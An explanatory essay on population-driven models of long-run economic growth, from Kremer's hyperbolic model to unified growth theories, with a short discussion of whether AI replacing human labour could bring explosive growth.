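# Population-driven models of long-run economic growth and what they imply for advanced AI

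## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Population-driven growth models are economic models in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology allows more people to live. Economists built them to explain why, over most of the last ten thousand years, the human population grew at a faster percentage rate as it got larger. This is odd because in biologists' standard models, an animal population grows at a constant percentage rate when food is unlimited, and more and more slowly once food begins to run short. Population-driven models now also figure in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some economists think that machines able to do people's work could restart this feedback between growth and invention.

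In his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer compiled world population estimates going back a million years. Five of them show the pattern.

| Date | World population (millions) | Growth per year from that date | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | about 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | about 1,200 years |
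| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | about 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | about 120 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | about 34 years |

Each growth rate is the average from the date shown to the next date in Kremer's full list, which is five thousand years later for the top row and ten years later for the bottom row. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, shown in the last column.

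From the top row to the bottom, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold, so the two rose roughly in proportion. The rise was less steady than the five rows suggest. In Kremer's list, population did not grow between 200 and 400, fell in the fourteenth century with the Black Death, and grew faster in the thousand years before AD 1 than in the thousand years after. The ancient figures are also rough estimates.

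### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A savings account that pays 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years whether it holds a hundred dollars or a million. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so that the doubling time does too. Exponential growth can be very slow, although people often use the word for anything that rises quickly. A population that grew at a constant 0.0045 percent a year would be growing exponentially.

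Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises with the size of the thing that is growing. If N is the population, the rule is

growth rate of N = c × N^B

where c is a constant and B, the scale exponent, sets how strongly the rate depends on size. With B = 0, size drops out and growth is exponential. With B = 1 the rate is strictly proportional to size, so a population that has doubled grows twice as fast in percentage terms and needs half as long to double again. The next table follows an imaginary population with B = 1 whose first doubling takes 1,000 years, beside an exponential one that starts the same way.

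| Size (start = 1) | Length of latest doubling, B = 1 | Year reached, B = 1 | Year reached, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 500 years | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 250 years | 1,750 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 125 years | 1,875 | 4,000 |
| 32 | 62.5 years | 1,937.5 | 5,000 |
| 1,024 | about 2 years | about 1,998 | 10,000 |

The waiting times of 1,000, 500, 250 years and so on never add up to more than 2,000 years. The formula therefore gives infinitely many doublings before year 2,000 and an infinite population at that date.

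This happens for any B above zero, however small, not only for B = 1. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the waiting times add up to a finite total. For B = 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and the total is about 3.4 times the first wait. If B is exactly zero, every doubling takes the same time and there is no final date. A statistician who estimates B from rough historical data is therefore trying to distinguish between curves that may look much alike over the years covered by the data but diverge completely afterward.

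The best-known curve of this kind dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to estimates of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied that it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, in each case about half the time left until the predicted date. When that date came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The prediction failed because people chose to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

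Nobody takes the infinity literally. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, repeats the economist Robert Solow's joke that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". A hyperbolic formula must stop describing the world before the date at which it reaches infinity, but the formula can't be used to work out when.

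### How people, land and ideas feed one another

Population figures don't measure how much people produce. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman's series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times $400, an estimate of what one person needs to subsist for a year. By 2019 GWP had reached $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so GWP and population follow nearly the same curve until then and diverge afterwards.

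Thousands of years of invention left most people about as poor as their ancestors. The usual explanation is that higher income raises population until income falls back to a customary level. This is called the Malthusian link, after Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798. If the farmers of a valley get a better plough, everyone eats better for a while and more children survive. Those children grow up and work the same fields, where each extra worker adds less food than the last. Food per person falls until it is about what it was before the plough.

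In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) say this account requires two conditions. Higher living standards must raise population growth, and some input, in this case land, must stay fixed. Comparing countries at dates between AD 1 and 1500, they found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person.

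England after the Black Death shows the link working in the other direction. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) found in *When Did Growth Begin?* that by 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. But the recovery was slow. They estimate that England needed more than a century to regain even half the population lost to a plague, so wages could stay well above the customary level for generations. A model in which population adjusts to technology at once can therefore be a poor approximation over a few centuries.

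The Malthusian link runs from technology to population. To get acceleration, the models also need population to affect technology, and this effect depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Any number of builders can use the Pythagorean theorem at once, whereas an hour of a surgeon's time can go to only one patient. Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts, minerals and a little sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Once somebody had found the right proportions, the recipe could save any number of children. Patents can restrict the use of an idea, and people can forget one, as they forgot Roman concrete, but use does not wear it out. So if each person is as likely as before to make a useful discovery, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many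 discoveries, and everybody in it can use all of them.

Nonrival ideas change how output responds to size, which economists call returns to scale. In Jones's example, adding a second computer factory with the same equipment, workers and materials as the first doubles output. This is called constant returns. Nobody has to invent the computer again, because both factories use the same design. If the stock of designs doubles too, output more than doubles, which is called increasing returns. The valley has diminishing returns because its labour grows while its fields stay fixed.

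Increasing returns speed growth up only if the inputs grow when output grows. Such inputs are called accumulable. Farm equipment is accumulable because a farmer can buy a second tractor after a good harvest, but land is not, because a good harvest doesn't enlarge the valley. Roodman works through an imaginary economy in which every input is accumulable, including technology. It starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output a year. A generation of investment doubles every input. The economy then has twice the labour and equipment, and better technology makes them twice as productive, so output quadruples. This allows four times as much investment in the next generation, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

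Most long-range forecasts rule this out from the start. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) reviewed studies that project GWP to 2100. He found that they all took the future number of workers from outside the model, often from United Nations projections, and that most assumed technology would improve at a constant rate. Under these assumptions, extra output can buy more machines but can't add people or speed up invention, so growth settles down to a steady rate. The main difference in Davidson's account of earlier history is that labour was also accumulable, as long as more food meant more people.

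That changed with the demographic transition, the historical fall in death rates and then in birth rates as countries grew richer. Population grows rapidly after death rates fall but before birth rates do, so Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* treats rapid population growth as a temporary phase. Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which rising output in the leading economies went with smaller families.

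For the world as a whole, the change came later. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, on Roodman's figures. By October 2025 the world had 8.25 billion people and had grown 0.8 percent over the previous twelve months, according to United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Had the growth rate stayed in proportion to population since 1960, it would now be about 5.5 percent. Births per woman fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say they think humanity has probably now dropped below replacement, the number of births that keeps a population level in the long run.

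### Three separate questions

Debates about these models tend to run together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that the models fit the past, meaning that growth sped up with the size of the population or the economy in about the way the equations require. People disagree about this because they give different weights to two trends in the historical record, both of which Davidson describes. Growth in gross world product first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900, so the second tenfold rise took much less time than the first. Yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2 percent a year for the last 150 years, with no sign of speeding up.

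Even if the model fits the data well, population may not be what drives growth. Growth might have risen with population because more people invent more, or because technology builds on itself and population follows. Kremer concedes that the world series alone cannot separate these explanations, and also uses modern growth rates and a comparison of societies that had no contact with one another. Ashraf and Galor point out that Kremer took the Malthusian half of the loop as given. Other economists look for causes in particular places and centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth in England to 1600, and the possible causes they list include the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the expansion of trade. The disagreement persists because many causes could produce the same rising curve, and people differ over which further evidence should decide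 among them.

The remaining claim is about what would happen if AI systems could do whatever people do, in production and in research. Output can buy machines, so labour would in effect become accumulable again. More ideas would raise output, more output would buy more AI systems, and those would produce more ideas, without the human population having to grow. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for GWP growth above 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3 percent. Davidson finds that many models designed only for the modern period also give explosive growth once machines can replace labour well enough, so someone can expect it without accepting the population story about the past, or accept that story and still doubt that explosive growth would follow. People disagree mostly about how completely machines could replace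 human workers, and whether a few tasks that still needed people would hold back all the rest.

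## Theory: how population and invention can speed each other up

Kremer's simple model of the loop needs only three equations. The first describes a world that lives off its land. Kremer writes total output as

Y = A × p^α

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. Land does not appear because its quantity never changes. The exponent α sets how much extra workers add when they have to share the same fields. With α = 2/3, twice as many people produce about 1.6 times as much. Dividing output by population gives income per person:

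y = A × p^(α − 1)

Because α − 1 is negative, income per person falls as population rises, unless technology improves.

The second equation is the Malthusian link in its strictest form. Kremer assumes that population moves at once to whatever size keeps income at its customary level, which he writes as ȳ. Rearranging the formula for income gives that size:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 2/3 the exponent is 3, so technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people at the old standard of living. For small changes, 1 percent better technology brings 3 percent more people. Output then rises by 3 percent, 1 from the technology and 2 from the additional workers, and income per person stays where it was. For any α,

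growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

The third equation is about invention. Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. (A footnote cites Ted Baxter, a character in an American television comedy, who planned to have six children in the hope that one of them would solve the world's population problem.) Kremer also assumes that existing technology helps inventors exactly as much as it helps farmers. Then

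growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Putting this into the line before it gives the result:

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of 1.

The equation is easy to solve because, although p curves upward ever more steeply, 1/p falls in a straight line. If the population starts at p₀, then after t years

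1/p = 1/p₀ − g × t / (1 − α)

The right-hand side reaches zero, and population reaches infinity, after (1 − α)/(g × p₀) years, which is 1 divided by the initial growth rate. A population initially growing at 0.1 percent a year would reach infinity in 1,000 years, whatever its size. Kremer mentions this only in a footnote, where he adds that the demographic transition prevents it.

The population in these equations is everyone who can eventually learn of an invention, so the equations don't imply that a populous country should grow faster than a less populous one. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because it could make better use of technology that other countries had invented.

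### A more general research equation

Nothing obliges technology to help inventors exactly as much as it helps farmers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that models built on this assumption conflict with the record of industrial countries, because they make growth depend on the scale of research. Kremer takes up the more flexible research equation that Jones had proposed in an earlier draft:

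change in A per year = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) sets how existing technology affects further invention. At φ = 1, the equation reduces to the simple one, in which a given number of people raise technology by the same percentage every year. At φ = 0, they add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the existing total. When φ is below zero, earlier discoveries make later ones harder, so even the absolute amount shrinks.

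The exponent ψ (psi) sets how the flow of inventions responds to population. It is 1 if twice as many people invent twice as much, below 1 if they often duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if each person is more inventive in a larger population. The economist Simon Kuznets argued for this last possibility from the concentration of innovation in cities, where people meet more often and can specialise.

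Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into one for percentage growth:

growth rate of A = g × p^ψ / A^(1 − φ)

Whenever φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a population of constant size achieves slower and slower percentage growth. Economists describe this by saying that ideas are getting harder to find. It might seem to rule out acceleration, but under the Malthusian link better technology also brings more people. With income held constant, A is proportional to p^(1 − α). Substituting this for A gives

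growth rate of p = constant × p^B, where B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Growth is hyperbolic if ψ is greater than (1 − α)(1 − φ). For example, if α = 2/3, ψ = 1 and φ = 0, each further percentage gain in technology takes twice as much research once technology has doubled. But the population looking for new ideas is then eight times as large, so growth is four times as fast.

The outcome depends on land's weight in production. Kremer notes that one third is on the high side. If the model includes capital, such as tools and buildings, and capital adjusts to its most profitable level, land's share of output replaces 1 − α in the formula for B. That share might be only a tenth, in which case 1 percent better technology would support 10 percent more people. The table lists B for several combinations.

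| Case | ψ | φ | Weight of land | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Each person adds a constant absolute amount | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same, with less weight on land | 1 | 0 | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| Ideas get harder to find quickly | 1 | −2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The same, with less weight on land | 1 | −2 | 1/10 | 0.7 |
| Population has no effect on invention | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |

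*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) derives a φ of roughly −2 from modern American data if ψ is 1. If φ had also been −2 in the past, growth would have been exponential with a land share of one third, but would still have accelerated with a land share of one tenth.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reaches a similar conclusion with a larger model, in which output adds to population, equipment and skills, and land again has a weight of a tenth. Growth in that model can feed on itself as long as the parameter comparable to φ is above −9, and Roodman estimates it at about −3 from American data. Decline can also feed on itself, because the model includes mortality and the wearing out of equipment. In one simulation, the economy exploded around 1800. When Roodman lowered the starting quantity of everything except people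 by a third of one percent, the economy dwindled away instead.

For any B above zero, the time left until infinity is 1/(B × current growth rate). A world growing at 0.1 percent a year has 1,000 years left if B is 1 and 2,000 if B is 0.5.

The last row of the table is the rival explanation of the past, in which technology builds on itself and population merely follows. With ψ at 0 and φ at 4, the population curve is the same as in the simple model. Kremer rejects this explanation because a doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. He says that technology had about doubled since the Second World War with no such acceleration. Any φ above 1 makes growth speed up at an increasing pace, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose by 1.5 points in the nineteenth century, from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, and by less than that in the twentieth, so Kremer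 concludes that φ is at most 1. Since his regressions put B near 1, ψ must then be about 1 or more.

The argument assumes that φ has not changed. Kremer concedes that it could have been 4 for most of history and fallen recently, but he doubts it, because one discovery should be more likely to lead to another under systematic science than when people invented by tinkering.

### Steady growth from the same equation

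In the cases above, population responded to technology. Suppose instead that it grows at a constant rate n, whatever happens to income. Technology can then grow at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction p^ψ / A^(1 − φ) grow equally fast. The top grows at ψ × n and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

growth rate of A = ψ × n / (1 − φ)

This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, and it requires φ to be below 1. The theory is called semi-endogenous because its model explains growth as the product of research, which makes growth endogenous, but takes population growth as given. The long-run growth rate does not depend on research productivity g or on the share of people who do research. Moving more people into research makes technology grow faster for a time and leaves it permanently better than it would have been,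 but in the long run the growth rate returns to where it was. If n is zero, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Kremer uses this formula to find one pair of exponents that fits both the distant past and the present, an idea he credits to the economist Robert Lucas. He assumes that technology now grows at 2 percent a year and that population in the economies that do most research grows at 1 percent, so ψ/(1 − φ) must equal 2. For the past he requires B to be 1, so with α = 2/3, ψ − (1 − φ)/3 must equal 1. The solution is φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. Two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution, so finding one does not test the model. It does show that the model can produce acceleration before the demographic transition and steady growth after it without a change in the process of invention itself.

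The reason is easiest to see from the speed at which technology's growth rate itself changes. The research equation implies that

percentage change in the growth rate of A = ψ × (growth rate of p) − (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A)

With Kremer's exponents, today's 1 percent population growth raises technology's growth rate by 1.2 percent of its current level each year, and 2 percent technology growth lowers it by the same amount, so growth is steady. If technology growth somehow rose to 3 percent, the downward effect would increase to 1.8 percent, and growth would slow down again. In a Malthusian world, by contrast, faster technology growth brings faster population growth. When technology grows by 1 percent, population grows by 3 percent, so the upward effect is 3.6 percent and the downward effect only 0.6 percent. Technology's growth rate then rises by 3 percent a year (from 1 percent to 1.03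 percent in the first year). At a growth rate of 2 percent it would rise twice as fast, so growth keeps accelerating.

Growth can take a long time to return to its long-run rate. Jones gives a formula for how long it takes to get halfway. With Kremer's φ and a long-run rate of 2 percent, if an economy put enough extra people into research to raise technology growth to 4 percent, technology would still be growing at 3 percent about 34 years later. Several decades of constant growth therefore don't prove that an economy has reached its long-run rate, particularly if its share of researchers has been rising.

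Semi-endogenous growth is steady only because the theory assumes steady population growth, which raises the question of why this assumption is better than assuming steady technological growth directly. Davidson describes most other explanations of constant growth as knife-edge, meaning that they work only if a parameter takes an exact value. If population is constant, for example, φ must be exactly 1, since growth dies away at any lower value and accelerates without limit at any higher one. Jones defends the population assumption on the grounds that living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Starting from one cell, a colony of bacteria that doubled every 20 minutes without running out of food would weigh as much as the Earth within two days. Jones doubts that better education could substitute indefinitely for growing numbers of researchers, because twenty years of schooling raise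 a researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, and the same schooling will do no more for the next generation. But biology explains only why a population can grow exponentially, not why people who choose the size of their families should keep its growth rate, n, constant or even positive.

### How rising income ends the acceleration

In the simple model, population adjusts immediately, so income never rises and families never have a reason to change their behavior. In Kremer's fuller model, population adjusts gradually, at a rate that depends on income. Population growth is zero at the customary income level, rises with income up to some maximum, and then falls as income rises further.

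Suppose population can grow by at most 2 percent a year, and keep α at 2/3. When technology grows at 0.1 percent a year, population has to grow at 0.3 percent to keep income per person from rising. It grows that fast only if income is slightly above the customary level, so income settles there. When technology growth reaches 0.5 percent, population has to grow at 1.5 percent, which requires a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly for as long as technology accelerates. Once technology grows faster than about 0.67 percent, no level of income produces enough births to stop income per person from rising. At 1 percent, it rises by a third of a percent a year even if population grows as fast as it can. People are soon rich enough to have smaller families, so population growth falls and income per person rises faster still.

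The loop therefore causes its own end. Technology growth keeps accelerating for a while after population growth starts to fall, because the population is still rising. The very long run depends on births at high incomes. If population growth settles at a constant positive rate and φ is below 1, the world reaches steady semi-endogenous growth. If population shrinks at high incomes, it eventually approaches zero, whatever the value of φ.

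The model's weak point is Kremer's assumption that population growth falls as income rises at high incomes. He cites evidence that fertility has fallen with rising income in recent times, and lists possible causes suggested by other economists, including the rising value of parents' time, especially women's, and the spread of education. But nothing else in the model produces the fall, and without this assumption population would keep growing at its maximum rate.

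### Lee's gentler acceleration and Boserup's crowded fields

The demographer Ronald Lee had already combined both halves of the feedback loop in a 1988 model. In Lee's model, as in Kremer's, natural resources are fixed, population growth rises with output per person, and technology grows faster when there are more people. But as Roodman explains, Lee made growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, whereas Kremer made them depend on powers.

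A one-variable version shows why that matters. Let the growth rate of N equal c × ln N. Each doubling of N then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles the growth rate. If N starts at 2 and its first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next three take about 585, 415 and 322 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so N remains finite at every date, even though it doubles 1,023 times in the first 10,000 years. Growth keeps accelerating in both models, but only in Kremer's does N become infinite at a finite date. The economic reasoning behind the two is very similar, so that date comes from the choice of formula as much as from the theory.

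Lee's reason for thinking that population raises technology came from the economist Ester Boserup. Followers of Malthus took farming methods as given and asked how many people those methods could feed. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, Boserup (1965) treated population as the cause and farming methods as the result. She measured the intensity of farming by how often people crop the same land. At one extreme, farmers clear a patch of forest, plant it for a year or two, and leave it for at least twenty years while the trees grow back. As population increases, they return after six to ten years, when only bush has grown, and eventually after a year or two, when there is only grass. Finally they plant every year, and in the most crowded places several times a year. Western Europe moved through this sequence from Neolithic times and reached annual cropping in the second half of the eighteenth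 century. Each step changes the rest of farm life, because people usually graze animals or hunt on fallow land, and when they begin to plant it they need new tools and other sources of fodder.

Farmers put off these steps because they mean more work. According to a commentary by the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, Boserup saw no incentive for people to intensify while they could meet their families' immediate needs, and she gave many examples of techniques people knew long before they used them.

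Kremer objects that if hardship made people inventive, rising incomes should have made them less so, yet income and the pace of technological change have risen together over most of history. This argument is strong for the last two centuries but weaker for the long period before them, when incomes rose little and density rose a great deal. Boserup was also writing mainly about when people adopt a method, not how they invent it. *A model of long-term population growth*, which includes Boserup's mechanism, shows population growing for dozens of generations as pressure pushes people to adopt one innovation after another, then stalling when few are left to adopt. For the process to continue for ten thousand years, people must keep inventing new methods, and Kremer's headcount argument is about how that happens.

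### Headcount and the other causes of invention

Many historians and economists would reject the premise that population size is what matters. Inventions may depend far more on whether people can read, whether they meet strangers with different techniques, and whether a ruler will confiscate what they earn. The equations above combine all these factors into a single number, g, which Kremer holds constant for a million years. Boyce (2003) complains that population-driven theories of history share a simple, reductionist logic in which each additional person multiplies either the good or the bad.

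Kremer accepts part of this. He notes that research productivity has been low in some poor and populous countries, naming India and China, and lets g, a person's chance of inventing something, rise with income as y^δ. Adding people to the same land makes each of them poorer, so in this version of the model a larger population could produce fewer inventions in total. With α = 2/3, that happens only if δ is above 3, so that g rises faster than the cube of income. With capital in the model and land's share at a tenth, g would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

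Even then, Kremer argues, the long-run pattern would hold. The calculation applies to a population that grows for some outside reason, such as a government policy or a change in how many children people want. In the model, population grew over most of history because technology had improved, and it grew just enough to keep income per person constant. Research productivity per person therefore stayed the same while the number of people rose. Differences in institutions can still explain why one country or century invents more than another, but Kremer expects them to average out over very long periods if they are independent of population.

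That proviso is hard to defend for literacy or contact. Larger populations built cities, and cities had schools and markets. To the extent that population growth caused these things, their effect belongs in ψ, which is how Kremer accommodates Kuznets's point about cities. But if literacy spread because of printing or the Reformation while population happened to be rising, an estimate of ψ will wrongly include the effect of literacy.

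Inventiveness could also have changed biologically. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins, 2013) models a larger population as having more mutations, some of which make people more inventive. Growth then depends on both the number of people and their average inventiveness, though as population takes off, nearly all the further acceleration comes from the number of people. The two models differ more after a disaster. In Kremer's model, if a change in climate halves the number of people the land can support, growth falls back to its rate when the population was last that small, and a world with frequent disasters might never become populous. In Collins's model, people keep the inventiveness they have evolved, so they recover faster each time.

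## Simulated histories: models of stagnation, take-off and falling birth rates

In Kremer's model, growth stops accelerating only because he assumes that rich families have fewer children. In the late 1990s several economists tried to derive the whole sequence of stagnation, take-off and small families from a single set of equations. Economists call this kind of model a unified growth model.

A model of long-run growth has to reproduce the three regimes of European history that Galor and Weil (1997) describe in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, published in final form in 2000. In the Malthusian regime, income per person hardly changed, and by one estimate its growth in Europe was zero between 500 and 1500. In the second regime, output grew faster, but most of the gain went into feeding more people. Total output in Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent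 between 1700 and 1820, and population grew about two-thirds as fast in both periods. In the modern regime, most of the growth in output raised income per person. Population grew 40 percent as fast as output between 1820 and 1870, and only 20 percent as fast between 1929 and 1990.

In England and Wales, birth rates rose until 1871, even as people grew richer. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 for those born around 1900.

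Economists usually check a unified growth model by calibration. They choose parameter values that make the model match certain facts, run it forward from a distant date, and see whether the rest of the path looks like history. A statistical test takes a claim, such as that population has no effect on invention, and calculates how unlikely the data would be if the claim were true. A calibrated model can match history closely without showing that population affects invention, since a model without that effect might match it just as closely. Roodman lists thirteen papers from 1995 to 2004 with models meant to reproduce the Industrial Revolution, most of which include two kinds of production. He found that only Kremer had used econometrics to compare a model of very long-run growth with data.

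### Jones: more people, and more of them paid to invent

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, final version 2001) has the simulation that goes furthest in matching historical data. It starts with 3.34 million people in 25,000 BC and moves forward 25 years at a time. People divide their time between work and raising children. Workers either produce goods on a fixed amount of land or look for new ideas, and the flow of ideas follows the research equation of the previous section, with φ below 1.

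Jones adds a number π (pi), the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patronage. Workers move between research and other work until both pay the same, so π is also the share of workers who do research. For example, if inventors receive 5 percent of output, they make up 5 percent of the workforce. If there were fewer inventors, each would earn more than other workers, and some of those workers would switch to research.

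A higher wage affects births in two opposite ways. It lets parents cover their basic needs with less work, which leaves more time for children. But it also raises the earnings they give up for each hour spent with a child. Jones assumes that people are fairly willing to trade children for goods, which makes the first effect stronger at low wages and the second stronger at high wages. As wages grow, births therefore rise and later fall. If people were less willing to make that trade, births would never start to fall. Jones also assumes that death rates fall as consumption rises.

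Once population settles down to a constant growth rate n, and if 1 percent more ideas raise output by 1 percent, income per person grows at the rate

[ψ / (1 − φ) − (1 − α)] × n

The first term is the gain from having more inventors, and the second is the loss from sharing the land among more people. Modern growth is possible only if the gain is larger than the loss.

In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Jones breaks this increase into three factors that multiply together. The last column compares the factors by their logarithms.

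| Source of the increase | Multiplies yearly ideas by | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 | 40% |
| Larger share of output paid to inventors | 245 | 48% |
| Earlier ideas that make new ones easier | 4 | 12% |

Population rose nearly 500-fold by 1900 in the figures Jones uses, but it contributes less than that because the model allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Jones calls the rising reward for invention the most important single cause of the transition to modern growth, ahead of population, even though the model is built around the feedback loop between people and ideas.

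That conclusion depends heavily on how Jones arrived at π. On its own, the model reproduces only the broad shape of history. To match the population figures exactly, Jones adds changes in π and temporary falls in productivity of the kind that wars and famines cause. The factor of 245 therefore comes from fitting the model to population figures, not from directly measuring patents and prizes over 27,000 years. It may include anything else the model omits that made people more inventive, such as literacy or the scientific method.

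In another run, Jones removes the large twentieth-century increase in π, and the Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later. Jones defines an industrial revolution as a large, sustained rise in living standards, and income per person in the United States rose perhaps tenfold in the 125 years before the paper. A change after 1900 can therefore delay an event that most people place before 1850.

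To test how much the model depends on a larger population producing more ideas, we can hold constant the number of people who could become researchers. This is more informative than setting ψ to zero, which would also cancel the effect of paying inventors, because population and pay both work through the number of researchers. On Jones's figures, yearly ideas would then have risen at most about a thousandfold (4 × 245). With φ below 1, the faster growth would also have been temporary, because the share of people who are researchers can't exceed 100 percent.

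### Galor and Weil: faster change makes schooling worthwhile

Parents in Jones's model have fewer children because wages are high. Galor and Weil instead attribute the fall in births to rapid technological change. They take the idea from the economist Theodore Schultz, who studied traditional farming. When methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. Schooling becomes more useful when methods keep changing, because the parents' knowledge goes out of date and children need to know how to judge new methods.

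In the model, parents whose income is comfortably above subsistence spend a fixed fraction of their time on children. Schooling makes each child take more of that time, so

children per parent = time spent on children / (basic time per child + time for schooling)

Suppose parents spend 30 percent of their time on children, and a child without schooling takes 15 percent. Each parent then has two children. For simplicity, each child in the model has only one parent, so the population doubles every generation. If schooling takes another 15 percent per child, each parent has one child and the population stays level. In the Malthusian part of the model, poorer parents must work longer to feed themselves and have less time for children, so a rise in their income brings more births.

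Galor and Weil assume that technology grows faster when people have more schooling and when there are more people. They also assume that, below some critical rate of technological progress, parents give their children no schooling at all. These assumptions together produce the take-off:

1. A small population makes slow progress, well below the critical rate. Better technology feeds more people, and income per person stays at subsistence.
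2. The larger population makes slightly faster progress. After many generations the economy could sustain either of two states, one with no schooling and slow progress and one with a lot of schooling and fast progress. It stays in the first because it started there.
3. Eventually the population is so large that progress passes the critical rate even without schooling. Parents start to educate their children, educated children invent more, and faster progress makes education more valuable still.
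4. Population growth rises at first, because better technology gives poor parents more time for children. Once parents are rich enough that additional income no longer has this effect, only the pull of schooling remains, and families get smaller.

The model produces both the timing of the take-off and the rise and fall in population growth, but the fall depends on a link between rapid change and schooling that Galor and Weil had to assume. The model fits less well in the middle regime. Taken literally, it keeps income per person at subsistence throughout that regime, although income in Europe was rising. Galor and Weil attribute this to their simplifying assumption that raising children takes only their parents' unpaid time. The model also makes no firm prediction about whether population will grow, shrink or stay level in the modern regime.

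Population appears to be essential, because without its effect on technology the third step never happens. An economy that started without schooling would make slow progress at a constant rate forever, unless an accident pushed it into the other state.

Galor and Weil describe a small change to their model that would allow take-off without population growth. If the value of schooling depended on how advanced technology is, rather than on how fast it is changing, even a constant population would slowly improve its technology until schooling became worthwhile. The same feedback between schooling and technology would then begin. Galor and Weil prefer their own version because the alternative in effect assumes that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones. Their argument is reasonable, but it concerns skills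 in particular periods, and the long-run path of population and income would look much the same in either version.

Galor and Weil described their model with general formulas and diagrams. In *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, Lagerlöf (2005) simulated it using specific formulas and numbers. In the paper's 2006 published version, population moves in cycles that die out as the economy enters modern growth.

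### Hansen and Prescott: from farm to factory

In *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998; final version 2002), population has no influence on invention. The model economy can produce its single good in two ways. The Malthus technology, which represents family farms, uses labour, capital and land, with land given a weight of 30 percent. The Solow technology, named after Robert Solow's growth model, represents factories and uses only labour and capital.

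Hansen and Prescott set constant, exogenous rates of improvement for both technologies. In each 35-year period, farm productivity rises by 3.2 percent and factory productivity by 52 percent. The factory method improves at this rate from the beginning, even while nobody uses it.

At first only farms are profitable. Population grows just fast enough to offset each improvement in farming, so wages and the return on capital stay constant. Factories would face these same constant costs, so as their productivity keeps rising they must eventually become profitable, and workers and capital start to move out of farming. Three generations later, farms use less than 1 percent of workers and capital. Land no longer limits output, a larger population no longer makes people much poorer, and growth in income per person approaches about 2 percent a year.

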